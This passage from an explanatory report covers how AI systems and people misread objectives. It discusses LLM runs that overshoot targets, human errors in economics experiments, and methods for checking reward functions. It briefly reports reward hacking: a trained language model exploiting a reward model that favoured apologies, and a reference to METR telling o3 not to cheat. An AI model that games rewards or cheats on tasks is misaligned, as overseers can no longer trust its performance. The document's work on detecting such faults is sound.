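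F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real errors it finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. OptArgus did better on every measure, with its largest gain on correct formulations. Still, it raised a false alarm on about one in seven correct formulations, and its scores on real errors were modest. When the researchers repeated the comparison using Qwen3-Max-Preview, the two systems were practically equal at naming the exact type of a planted error (36.9% and 36.8%).

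When Li and colleagues removed the specialists' detailed guidance but kept the division of work among them, the F1 for objective errors fell from 0.541 to 0.020. Dividing the work was not enough without instructions about which differences to report and which to ignore.

A detector with these error rates could flag suspicious formulations for a person to check, but it couldn't guarantee that an objective has the right sign. The test problems were also fairly easy. Li and colleagues left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, because those models would have made too few mistakes to study.

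### When more is better only up to a point

For some metrics, whether a higher value is better depends on the current value. A call centre may want its staff on calls for about 80% of their shift, because they have too little to do at 60% and no time to rest at 95%. A tool that learns "raise this number" while the figure is below the target will be wrong as soon as the figure passes it.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks of this type. In the simplest task, a model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target. At each step it chose how much to consume, and the quantity also changed at random by between −5 and +3. Each unit consumed earned one point. When the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, so it lost 110 points for being 11 units too high. The model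 received each type of reward separately, along with a full history of its actions and their results.

Each model played each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but some runs went wrong when there were two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both quantities well for 41 steps, then kept consuming for the second one although it was already above target. By the end, that quantity was 227 units too high.

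In another run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by five units nearly every time it acted on the second quantity. At step 99, it consumed 325 units and the quantity was 10,984 above target. Under the reward formula, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess.

Another task rewarded the model for increasing two quantities, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. The model could divide ten units between them at each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly, but in one run it gave all ten units to the first quantity from step 11 until the end. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, whereas giving them to the neglected quantity would have earned about 6.3 and also reduced the penalty. A hint to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

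Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't think the models misunderstood the task. The models had handled a single target well, and most failures began after they had been performing well for a while, with plenty of room left in the context window. One of their hypotheses is that the models began to imitate their own recent answers, so a run of increases led to more increases. Another is that under uncertainty the models fell back on the assumption that more of everything always brings more reward.

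The first hypothesis describes a loss of control, and the second is closer to a misreading that develops over time. Early success rules out a misreading at the start, but it doesn't show what the model was pursuing at step 90. One could test this by giving the model the state from step 90 without its history. If it then acted sensibly, the history would be the likely cause. The models were already small when Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested them in early 2025. The results therefore show that this type of failure can happen, but they are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026.

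### Learning from a minus sign

The penalties in these runs were given in context, as text in the prompt, without any retraining. GPT-4o mini received large penalties step after step and continued as before. A model that has misread the direction of its metric will correct itself only if it treats such penalties as a reason to change its behavior.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal signal of this sort in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which an assistant must revise paragraphs to fit a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The user answers each attempt only with +1 or −1. Eventually the assistant discovers the rule, and from then on it satisfies it on the first try.

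The researchers fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They took the first paragraph written after the discovery and compared the activations before and after the word or mark that satisfied the rule. They called the average difference, which is a direction in the space of activations, the value axis. A high position on it should mean the current approach is going well. For 25 rules that they had not used to build the axis, a word from after the rule was satisfied scored higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time.

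The axis also tracked the model's behavior outside this game. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's position on the axis dropped when it began to backtrack with phrases such as "Wait". The model backtracked more often when the researchers pushed its activations towards low value, and less often when they pushed them towards high value. The axis therefore seems to influence whether the model persists with its approach.

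The axis tracks whether the model is succeeding at the goal as it understands it, so the model can't necessarily tell when it has misread its objective. If a model thinks abandonment should rise, its position on the axis might well be high while callers are hanging up.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They used direct preference optimization to train versions of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word from a list. The chosen word had the highest value of the options 21% of the time before training and 36.2% afterwards. They trained other versions to avoid a word by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, and the avoided word then had the lowest value 27.3% of the time, up from 21.9%. Both kinds of training shifted the model's internal estimate of how well it was doing to match the labels, so accidentally swapping the labels should shift it too.

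Training moved the preferred words more than the avoided ones, perhaps because ruling out one word gives little information about which other word to choose. The same is true in the hidden-rule game. Suppose there are 50 equally likely rules and each attempt tests one of them. A +1 then identifies the rule, while a −1 leaves 49 possibilities. But if the model only has to learn whether a number should go up or down, one clear −1 is as informative as a +1. Negative feedback should therefore be especially good at correcting a reversed direction, provided the model knows that the minus sign means "bad" and acts on it.

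Negation can reverse the direction of an instruction. "Cut the share of calls that nobody answers" contains two reversals, "cut" and "nobody", so the share of answered calls should rise. "Avoid cutting the share of calls that nobody answers" adds a third, so the answered share should not rise. A reader who misses one of these reversals gets the direction wrong.

Qwen3-8B could handle at least one simple negation. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the model towards high value, it said "yes" more often if asked whether an answer was correct, and less often if asked whether the answer was incorrect. The models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiments also mostly obeyed when told not to exploit a specific feature of a task. Neither result shows how well current models follow an instruction with several negations, especially after a long series of other messages.

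### How often current models get the direction wrong

Li and colleagues' counts are the best evidence that direction errors are now rare. DeepSeek-v3.2 made at most two reversals in 484 formulations, and Qwen3.5-Plus made none. Zero reversals in 484 formulations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The stronger models that Li and colleagues left out would presumably have done at least as well.

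Tests of language models as optimizers support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In results added after its first version, *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes two main failures in GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. Either the software couldn't read the model's output, or the search stopped making progress. The search stagnated in 5 of 60 runs with GPT-5-mini, 1 with DeepSeek-V4 and 16 with Qwen3.5. The survey doesn't list reversed objectives as a main type of failure, but they could have caused some of the stagnation. A model that optimized in the wrong direction would also make little progress if the selector kept rejecting its suggestions.

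Li and colleagues' problems were also clearer than many real instructions, because their experts kept a problem only if its description was unambiguous in every way that mattered. Their counts therefore show how often models reverse a clearly stated direction, but are little evidence of what models do when a manager leaves the direction out.

Leaving out the direction is harmless for many metrics, because nearly everyone knows that errors should be low and accuracy high. It is riskier when the direction depends on what the metric's name refers to. In British business, "turnover" can mean a company's sales, which it usually wants to increase, or the rate at which staff leave, which it usually wants to reduce. A model told only "the metric is turnover" has to work out which meaning is intended before it can choose a direction. It might choose correctly from the file it is working on, but if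 the file contains both figures and nothing shows which one the manager meant, a more capable model has no advantage.

These ambiguous cases could account for most of the remaining errors. Suppose a company's managers write 10,000 instructions, and 5% of them leave the direction open. If the company's model reverses 10% of those and 0.1% of the clear ones, it would make about 50 reversals on the 500 ambiguous instructions and fewer than 10 on the other 9,500. A better model could reduce both numbers, but the managers could prevent most of the 50 by adding a phrase such as "lower is better" or "this means staff leaving".

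## People who misread what they are paid or asked to achieve

People can also misread an objective, such as a payment rule, which they usually receive in words. Their errors are hard to measure because people also have their own preferences. Someone who asks $5 for a mug may have misunderstood how the sale works, or the mug may be worth $5 to them. Economists avoid this problem by using an object whose value they already know.

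### A card worth two dollars

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave each student a card that they could redeem for $2 or try to sell for more. The student wrote down an offer, then removed a piece of tape to reveal a random posted price between $0 and $8. If the posted price was at least as high as the offer, the student sold the card at the posted price. Otherwise the student redeemed it for $2.

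This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, named after the three researchers who proposed it in 1964. Researchers often use it to find out what an object is worth to someone. A seller's offer determines whether the sale happens but not the price, so sellers do best by naming the lowest price they would accept, which is $2 for the card.

| Posted price | Student who offers $2 gets | Student who offers $5 gets |
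|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $2 |
| $4 | $4 | $2 |
| $7 | $7 | $7 |

If every price is equally likely, an offer of $b$ dollars earns on average

$$\frac{b}{8}\times 2 + \int_b^8 \frac{p}{8}\,dp = 4.25 - \frac{(b-2)^2}{16}$$

An offer of $5 therefore costs the student about 56 cents, while an offer of $2.50 costs less than 2 cents.

Only 41 of the 245 students (16.7%) made an offer within five cents of $2. The offers were too high on average and depended on the highest price that could come up, although that price should have made no difference. When the students tried again after seeing their results, 31% got it right.

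Cason and Plott concluded that many students had taken the rule for a first-price auction, in which a successful seller receives the amount they asked for. Some students' own statements about what they should be paid fitted this explanation. Under first-price rules, an offer of $b$ earns

$$\frac{b}{8}\times 2 + \left(1-\frac{b}{8}\right) b$$

on average, which is highest when $b$ is 5. A student who asked for $5 may therefore have made the best possible choice under a rule that did not apply. Cason and Plott call this a game form misconception, a mistaken belief about how one's choices lead to payoffs.

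Anyone who took the offers at face value would have inferred that a $2 card was worth $5 to some of its owners, and might then have proposed a psychological theory to explain why. If the item had been a mug, nobody would have known that the inference was wrong. Cason and Plott warned that mistakes can "masquerade" as unusual preferences in this way.

The payoffs may also explain why a second attempt helped so little. Suppose a student who believes in the first-price rule asks for $5. If the posted price is below $5, the student gets $2, as expected. The result contradicts the belief only when the posted price is above $5, which happens three times in eight, and then the student gets more than expected and has little reason to complain.

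### Other explanations for the wrong offers

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the wrong offers but doubted that people make them because they think they are in a first-price auction. If that were the reason, people should do well in a real first-price auction, but their choices in closely related tasks did not fit this prediction. In a working-paper version, Courty, Bull and colleagues (2017) concluded that people must also have other misconceptions. When people saw both tasks side by side, they treated them as the same, despite a warning that they were different.

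Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, ran a similar test with 269 students in Athens. The card was worth €5 and prices again ranged from 0 to 8. Half the students sold it under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, where the best offer is €5, and half under a first-price rule, where the best offer is €6.50. While they decided, some students had to remember one letter and others six.

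If students were mistaking the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule for the first-price rule, the extra load should have pushed their offers under it towards €6.50. Instead, it made those offers look more random. Drichoutis and Nayga found no evidence of the misconception. Students who scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to make poor offers under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, but not under the first-price rule.

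Random offers could also explain part of the upward bias in the original experiment. Offers picked at random between $0 and $8 average $4, twice the card's value, because the range extends further above $2 than below it. An average above $2 therefore doesn't show that people shared the same belief.

The errors may also come from carelessness, since small ones cost people almost nothing. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, tested the effect of payment in three experiments with more than 3,800 people. In the version with the card, paying people for every round, for one round, only with some probability, or not at all made no difference to their errors. Offers moved closer to the right answer when the card was worth more, and further away when the range of prices was wider.

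The first-price misconception predicts both of these effects, but random guessing could also produce them, so these results don't show which is responsible. Under first-price rules, the best offer for a card worth $v$ with a top price of $m$ is $(m+v)/2$, which is too high by $(m-v)/2$. That error shrinks as the card's value rises and grows as the price range widens. Random guessing also produces larger errors over a wider range, and smaller ones as the right answer moves towards the middle of the range.

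Drichoutis and colleagues doubted that misunderstanding was responsible, because they had given examples and excluded people who rushed through the instructions or failed both attention checks. These precautions don't rule out misunderstanding, since someone can read a rule attentively and still misunderstand it. There is strong evidence that people misprice the card, but not that they mistake the rule for a first-price auction.

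### The endowment effect among people who understood

Cason and Plott's warning mattered most for the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it. Many economists consider the effect a real feature of human preferences, but much of the evidence comes from experiments with rules like this one. If owners overstate their prices because they misread the rule, these experiments could show an endowment effect that doesn't exist.

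Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, looked for the endowment effect among people who had shown that they understood the task. They assigned 139 students in Zurich to be buyers or sellers, first of a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs and then of a box of chocolates. The students chose whether to trade at each of 21 prices from 0 to 20 francs, using a list that displayed the result of each choice. They also had to calculate their own payoff at every price, and earned 2 francs if they got them all right on the first attempt.

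For the card, 98 students (70.5%) switched between 8 and 9 francs, as they should have. Another 17 valued the card too low and 24 too high, so the mistakes had no clear direction. Bartling and colleagues then picked out the 81 students who had priced the card correctly and made no error in either set of calculations.

| Object and group | Buyers would pay | Sellers would accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
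| Card, everyone | 8.43 | 9.01 | 0.58 |
| Chocolates, everyone | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
| Chocolates, the 81 who showed they understood | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| Chocolates, the other 58 | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

The 81 students who had made no mistakes still asked for about 65% more as sellers than they offered as buyers, so the endowment effect probably doesn't come entirely from misreading the rule. The gap was larger among the students who had made mistakes, so confusion may exaggerate the effect. But the difference between the two groups comes mostly from selling prices, and it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

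The card serves the same purpose as the known fine in the earlier discussion of inferring objectives from behaviour. A student who prices the card correctly has understood the rule but may still misjudge how much they would enjoy the chocolates. Bartling and colleagues therefore claimed only that confusion about the rule could not explain the gap, not that the gap reflects what the chocolates were really worth to people.

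### Kindness or confusion

People who misread how they are paid can also look generous. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In Andreoni's (1995) *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, players in groups of five each had 60 tokens. Each token a player kept earned that player one cent, and each token in the pot earned every member of the group half a cent.

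Putting a token in the pot therefore costs the giver half a cent but earns the group two and a half cents. If everyone gives everything, each player gets $1.50, compared with 60 cents if nobody gives anything. But a player who keeps all 60 tokens while the others give everything gets $1.80. A player who cares only about money should give nothing, whatever the others do.

In public goods games, people usually start by giving about half their tokens to the group, even though each player would earn the most by giving nothing. They could be giving out of kindness, or they could have misunderstood how to earn the most. Since nobody can give less than zero, anyone who is wrong about the best amount will give something. If the best choice were instead 30 tokens out of 60, players who guessed at random would also average 30, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that they understood the game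 perfectly.

Andreoni separated the two motives by changing how players were paid. In one condition, a player's cash depended only on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving then lowered a player's rank and couldn't raise the group's total payment, which was fixed. Anyone who still gave was probably confused. In another condition, players saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, so Andreoni could separate the effect of paying by rank from the effect of knowing one's rank. Each condition had 40 economics students, who played ten rounds in groups that changed every round.

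| Condition | Gave something, round 1 | Gave something, round 10 | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80% | 55% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 90% | 35% | 22.8% |
| Pay by rank | 65% | 7.5% | 12.6% |

On average over the ten rounds, 25.5% of players gave something when pay depended on rank, which Andreoni attributed to confusion. Another 31.25% gave when they could see their rank but received ordinary pay, which he attributed to kindness. A further 15.5% gave in the ordinary game, and they could have been either kind or confused. Kindness therefore accounted for between 43% and 67% of the giving, which Andreoni summarized as about half kindness and half confusion.

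The share of givers explained by confusion fell quickly, from 81% in the first round to about 14% in the last. The method can also count kindness as confusion. One player in the pay-by-rank condition understood the game and kept everything for five rounds, then started giving everything away to "give others a chance".

In public-goods games with other people, many players are "conditional cooperators", who give more when the rest of the group gives more. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers instead, which removed the motive for kindness. Players still divided into the same types, and about half were conditional cooperators, a behaviour economists had often attributed to a sense of fairness. People who misunderstood how to earn the most gave more than those who understood.

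Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that people may follow social norms even when they play with a computer. Their players had to answer questions about the game correctly before starting. Afterwards, the researchers asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. Only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in the other got it wrong.

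That low figure depends heavily on the question. In Wang and colleagues' second study, 74% of players wrongly answered Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question, which was whether the most profitable amount to give depends on what the others give. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. They suggested that a player could answer Wang and colleagues' question correctly and still believe that giving would influence the others in the same round. Such a player would give to earn more, but would look like someone who cared about fairness. Strømland and colleagues also cited a study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40% of the 2,042 participants wrongly answered a question like Wang and colleagues' after passing a quiz.

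Fosgaard and Wengström, who both worked on that study, raised further objections in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024). They noted that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that their instructions had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with fewer practice questions. They also noted that players had given substantial amounts to computers.

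Fosgaard and Wengström also mentioned that people gave less to computers when the instructions called the payments "donations" than when they called them "investments". If people gave to computers mainly out of habits of generosity, the word "donation" would probably have increased giving. The result makes more sense if some players took "investment" to mean that putting money in would bring more back. Andreoni's instructions also used the language of investment, which may have added to the early confusion.

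The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' side comes from an experiment that tried to correct the supposed mistake. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. If people had been giving because they misread the game, this should have reduced their contributions, but it had no statistically significant effect. As with METR's instructions to o3 not to cheat, this makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. However, the test works only if players understood what they were told, and the 74% figure suggests that some players can pass a quiz without understanding what it covers.

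Researchers also disagree about why giving declines from round to round. Andreoni suspected that kind players gave up when others did not reciprocate. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested this with 616 people in Switzerland. Earlier experiments had usually shown players both what the others gave and their own earnings, so either could have caused the decline. When the researchers separated the two, contributions fell most among players who saw their own earnings. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

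Many contributors probably misunderstand at first how to earn the most and correct this as they play, while others understand the game and give anyway. Andreoni's half-and-half split can't be assumed to hold for people in general, because it comes from 120 students given one set of instructions, and even among them the split changed from round to round.

### Choices that push the wrong way

Everyone in these games understood the objective, in that they knew more money was better, but some players were wrong about whether an action would raise or lower their earnings, and earned less by mistake. Andreoni's pay-by-rank condition gives a rough measure of how often this happened. In the first round, 26 of the 40 players (65%) gave tokens away although this lowered their rank and their pay. By the tenth round, only 3 did. Some of the 26 may have been experimenting, so 65% is better treated as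 an upper limit on the share who misunderstood how giving affected their pay.

A simpler game shows how much the presentation matters. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. If they choose 20 and 50, the average is 35 and the target is about 23, so 20 wins. With two players the lower number always wins, so no choice is better than zero. Many people choose higher numbers, which some researchers had taken as a sign that people can't think strategically.

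*The control of game form recognition in experiments* (2008) argues instead that some players did not recognize how their numbers led to winning when the instructions were abstract. When the researchers put an equivalent game in a familiar setting, players understood what to aim for and could reason well enough to choose the best strategy.

Voters face a similar problem when "yes" on a ballot means repealing a law. Suppose 60% of voters want to keep the law. If one voter in five on each side gets the question backwards, 56% will vote to keep it. As with swapped preference labels, the majority shrinks but remains a majority as long as fewer than half the voters make the mistake.

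Errors are more dangerous when one side makes more of them. If the campaign for repeal explains the wording better, perhaps 5% of its supporters vote the wrong way, compared with 25% of those who want to keep the law. Then only 47% vote to keep the law, although 60% want to, and it is repealed. Anyone who looked only at the result would conclude that most voters wanted it repealed. A survey that asked people both how they had voted and whether they wanted the law could reveal the mistake.

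## Checking an objective function before optimization starts

Anyone can check an objective written as code or a reward model by giving it made-up outcomes and looking at the scores. The simplest check uses a few outcomes whose ranking is already known. For example, a call-centre manager knows that, for the same wages, a staff rota that loses 5% of callers is better than one that loses 20%. If the scheduling tool maximizes its objective and the rota that loses 20% scores higher, something has the wrong sign.

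The manager should look at the number that reaches the optimizer, since later code may flip it. A better check is to give the whole system a problem with only these two rotas and see which it picks. This also tests whether the solver or training loop maximizes or minimizes. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to run one update on a good output and a bad one and see which becomes more likely. That would probably have exposed the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 accident. It would not reveal a reversed KL penalty, because the penalty is zero until the model starts to drift.

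### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published reward functions often fail simple tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. It examines ten of those papers closely, often drawing on correspondence with their authors.

| What to look for | What they found, or their example |
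|---|---|
| Rewards for how to do the task instead of for its outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| A ranking that contradicts what nearly everyone prefers | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much tolerance for risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that agents learn to use | A car that always stayed in the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | A reward that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
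| Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could calculate gave the crash a higher score. This can happen even if every sign is right. For example, if a car earns 10 points over a full trip and loses 3 for a collision, crashing halfway earns 2 points and staying parked earns none. That fault is a misspecification, but the same test would also catch a reversed penalty.

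The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0$$

This gives a $p$ of 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for those teenagers. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.)

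A heavy penalty for crashing may teach an untrained driving policy not to move at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also noted that some of the checks, such as looking for behaviour the reward encourages by accident, are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

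### Measuring partial agreement

A reward may get some comparisons right and others wrong. Muslimani and colleagues measure this with the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did and what happened, from start to finish. A person ranks several trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings:

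$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

Suppose the manager ranks four weeks at the call centre as A > B > C > D. As before, the intended score is the negative of the sum of wages and the percentage of callers lost.

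| Week | Callers lost (%) | Wages | Correct score | Everything reversed | Only wages reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | −14 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 11 | −16 | 16 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 9 | −29 | 29 | −11 |
| D | 20 | 11 | −31 | 31 | −9 |
| **Coefficient** | | | **+1** | **−1** | **+0.33** |

The global reversal is unmistakable. Reversing only the wages swaps A with B and C with D, which leaves four pairs right and two wrong, so the coefficient is $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. This could easily pass for noise, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four weeks score 0.33 or higher, so a random ranking would do this well three times in eight. The manager might also blame their own ranking, since both swaps are between weeks next to each other in the ranking, which are the easiest to mix up.

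Comparing pairs that differ in only one feature reveals the fault. A and C have the same wages but lose different numbers of callers, and the faulty score ranks them correctly, as it does B and D. A and B differ only in wages, as do C and D, and the score ranks both pairs backwards, so the wages term must have the wrong sign. One pair per term is enough if more of that term is always better or always worse. A term with a target, such as keeping staff on calls for 80% of their shift, needs a pair on each side of the target.

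Knox and colleagues recommend a similar test for loopholes. They take a trajectory that contains unwanted behaviour, make the smallest change that removes it, and check whether the original still scores higher. The same approach works for text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model being trained exploited this until training collapsed. Scoring a few answers with and without an apology might have revealed the problem beforehand.

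Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven participants with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that had to stay fed but could not eat while thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They picked it 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings.

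The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes. The study left out the time it takes to rank trajectories. A short list may be enough, since coefficients from 12 varied trajectories closely matched those from 1,200 in this task.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone could see the total reward for each clip, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within each. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

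### Known rankings for learned and machine-written rewards

Language models now write reward functions too, and checking these against a known ranking can screen out bad ones before training. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model write and revise reward code for simulated robots. After the first round, their system used each new version to score earlier successes and failures, and skipped training if too few successes outscored the failures.

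A known-ranking test checks whether an objective function scores known successes above known failures. The test can compare average reward per step, because failed attempts tend to last longer and can collect more in total, but averaging can hide a real fault. Suppose a success earns 1 point a step for 10 steps and a failure earns 0.5 points a step for 50. The success has the higher average, but the failure has the higher total, 25 against 10, so an agent that maximizes total reward would learn to prolong failed attempts. The test should add up rewards in the same way as the optimizer.

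*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models that score text on 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. Guessing scores 25%, and the best reward model listed scored 84.1%. A good reward model with its sign flipped would score far below 25%, so this test would easily catch a global reversal.

A high score is less informative about how well training will go. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model being trained came from different lineages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not always produce better models after training. It suggests this is because most scores on that benchmark are already above 90%, so the remaining differences matter less than how easily a model can exploit the reward.

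### Measuring the distance between two rewards

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two reward functions over many situations without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first remove potential shaping, the bonuses that cancel over time. They then calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of steps and turn it into a distance:

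$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, even if one is ten times as large as the other. A reward and its negation have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

Choosing a rota is a single step, so there is no shaping to remove. The distance depends heavily on the sample. Over weeks A to D, the score with reversed wages is only 0.13 from the correct one, because wages hardly vary. Over the four rotas used earlier to illustrate sign errors, whose wages range from 2 to 20, the distance is 0.58.

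Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, yet its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from an agent moving at random and almost zero when it came from an expert, because both rarely went near the spot. A mixture of the two agents covered more of the maze and gave a distance of 0.397.

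EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it also scores steps that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these steps fall outside the data used to train learned reward functions, where their values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances between reward functions that take the environment into account. STARC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute reward among chance outcomes and give the same reward on average. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one in place of the other can do only limited harm, and a large distance guarantees that it could do substantial harm. EPIC lacks this two-sided guarantee.

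In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual harm was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a robot-arm simulation, the negated reward was correctly farthest from the original under STARC, at 1.71. But the STARC estimate for an equivalent reward was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because sampling noise adds up. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but using them to set a pass mark is risky.

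Both methods need a reference reward. A distance of 1 shows that two rewards point in opposite directions, but not which one is right. Someone who had the correct reward could usually optimize it directly, so the comparison is most useful when a trusted version exists for another reason. After a code refactor, for example, developers can compare the old reward with the new one and investigate any distance above zero.

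Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no reference exists, developers could train several reward models using different methods or data and look for clusters, since a larger cluster is more likely to be right. This fails if all the models learned from the same swapped labels. An independent measure is safer, and one may already exist. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job as the metrics used to evaluate text, although researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. On a hard test of English-to-Chinese translation, a three-year-old metric picked the better translation 86% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 80% of the time. A team training a translation model could compare its reward with that metric, and a strong negative correlation would be a good reason to stop.

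### Warning signs from a solver

In mathematical optimization, a solver can sometimes reveal a reversed objective. If a planner wants the cheapest rota with enough staff each hour, but the code maximizes wages and sets no upper limit on staff, the solver can report that the problem is unbounded, meaning that the objective can improve without limit.

Optimizing in the wrong direction makes a problem unbounded only if the constraints don't limit the objective in that direction. If a call centre has 40 desks, a solver that maximizes staffing by mistake fills all 40 and reports an optimal solution. A problem may also be unbounded because it lacks a constraint, even though the direction is right, as when a planner maximizes calls answered and forgets to limit working hours. A suspiciously empty answer is another clue, since a solver that minimizes a factory's profit by mistake may recommend making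 nothing.

Some modelling software also rejects certain objectives because of their shape. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, so a solver can find its minimum by going downhill. Maximizing it is generally much harder. CVXPY, a Python library, therefore lets users minimize convex functions and maximize concave ones, which curve downwards, but not the reverse. If a planner penalizes the square of each person's overtime and accidentally maximizes the total penalty, CVXPY raises an error before the solver starts.

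Convexity rules can't detect a reversed linear objective, such as a plain sum of wages, because a linear function is both convex and concave. They can also miss a reversed linear term inside a convex objective. A planner who gets no error still needs to score a few known rotas or use a detector such as OptArgus.

### Outcomes that the tests leave out

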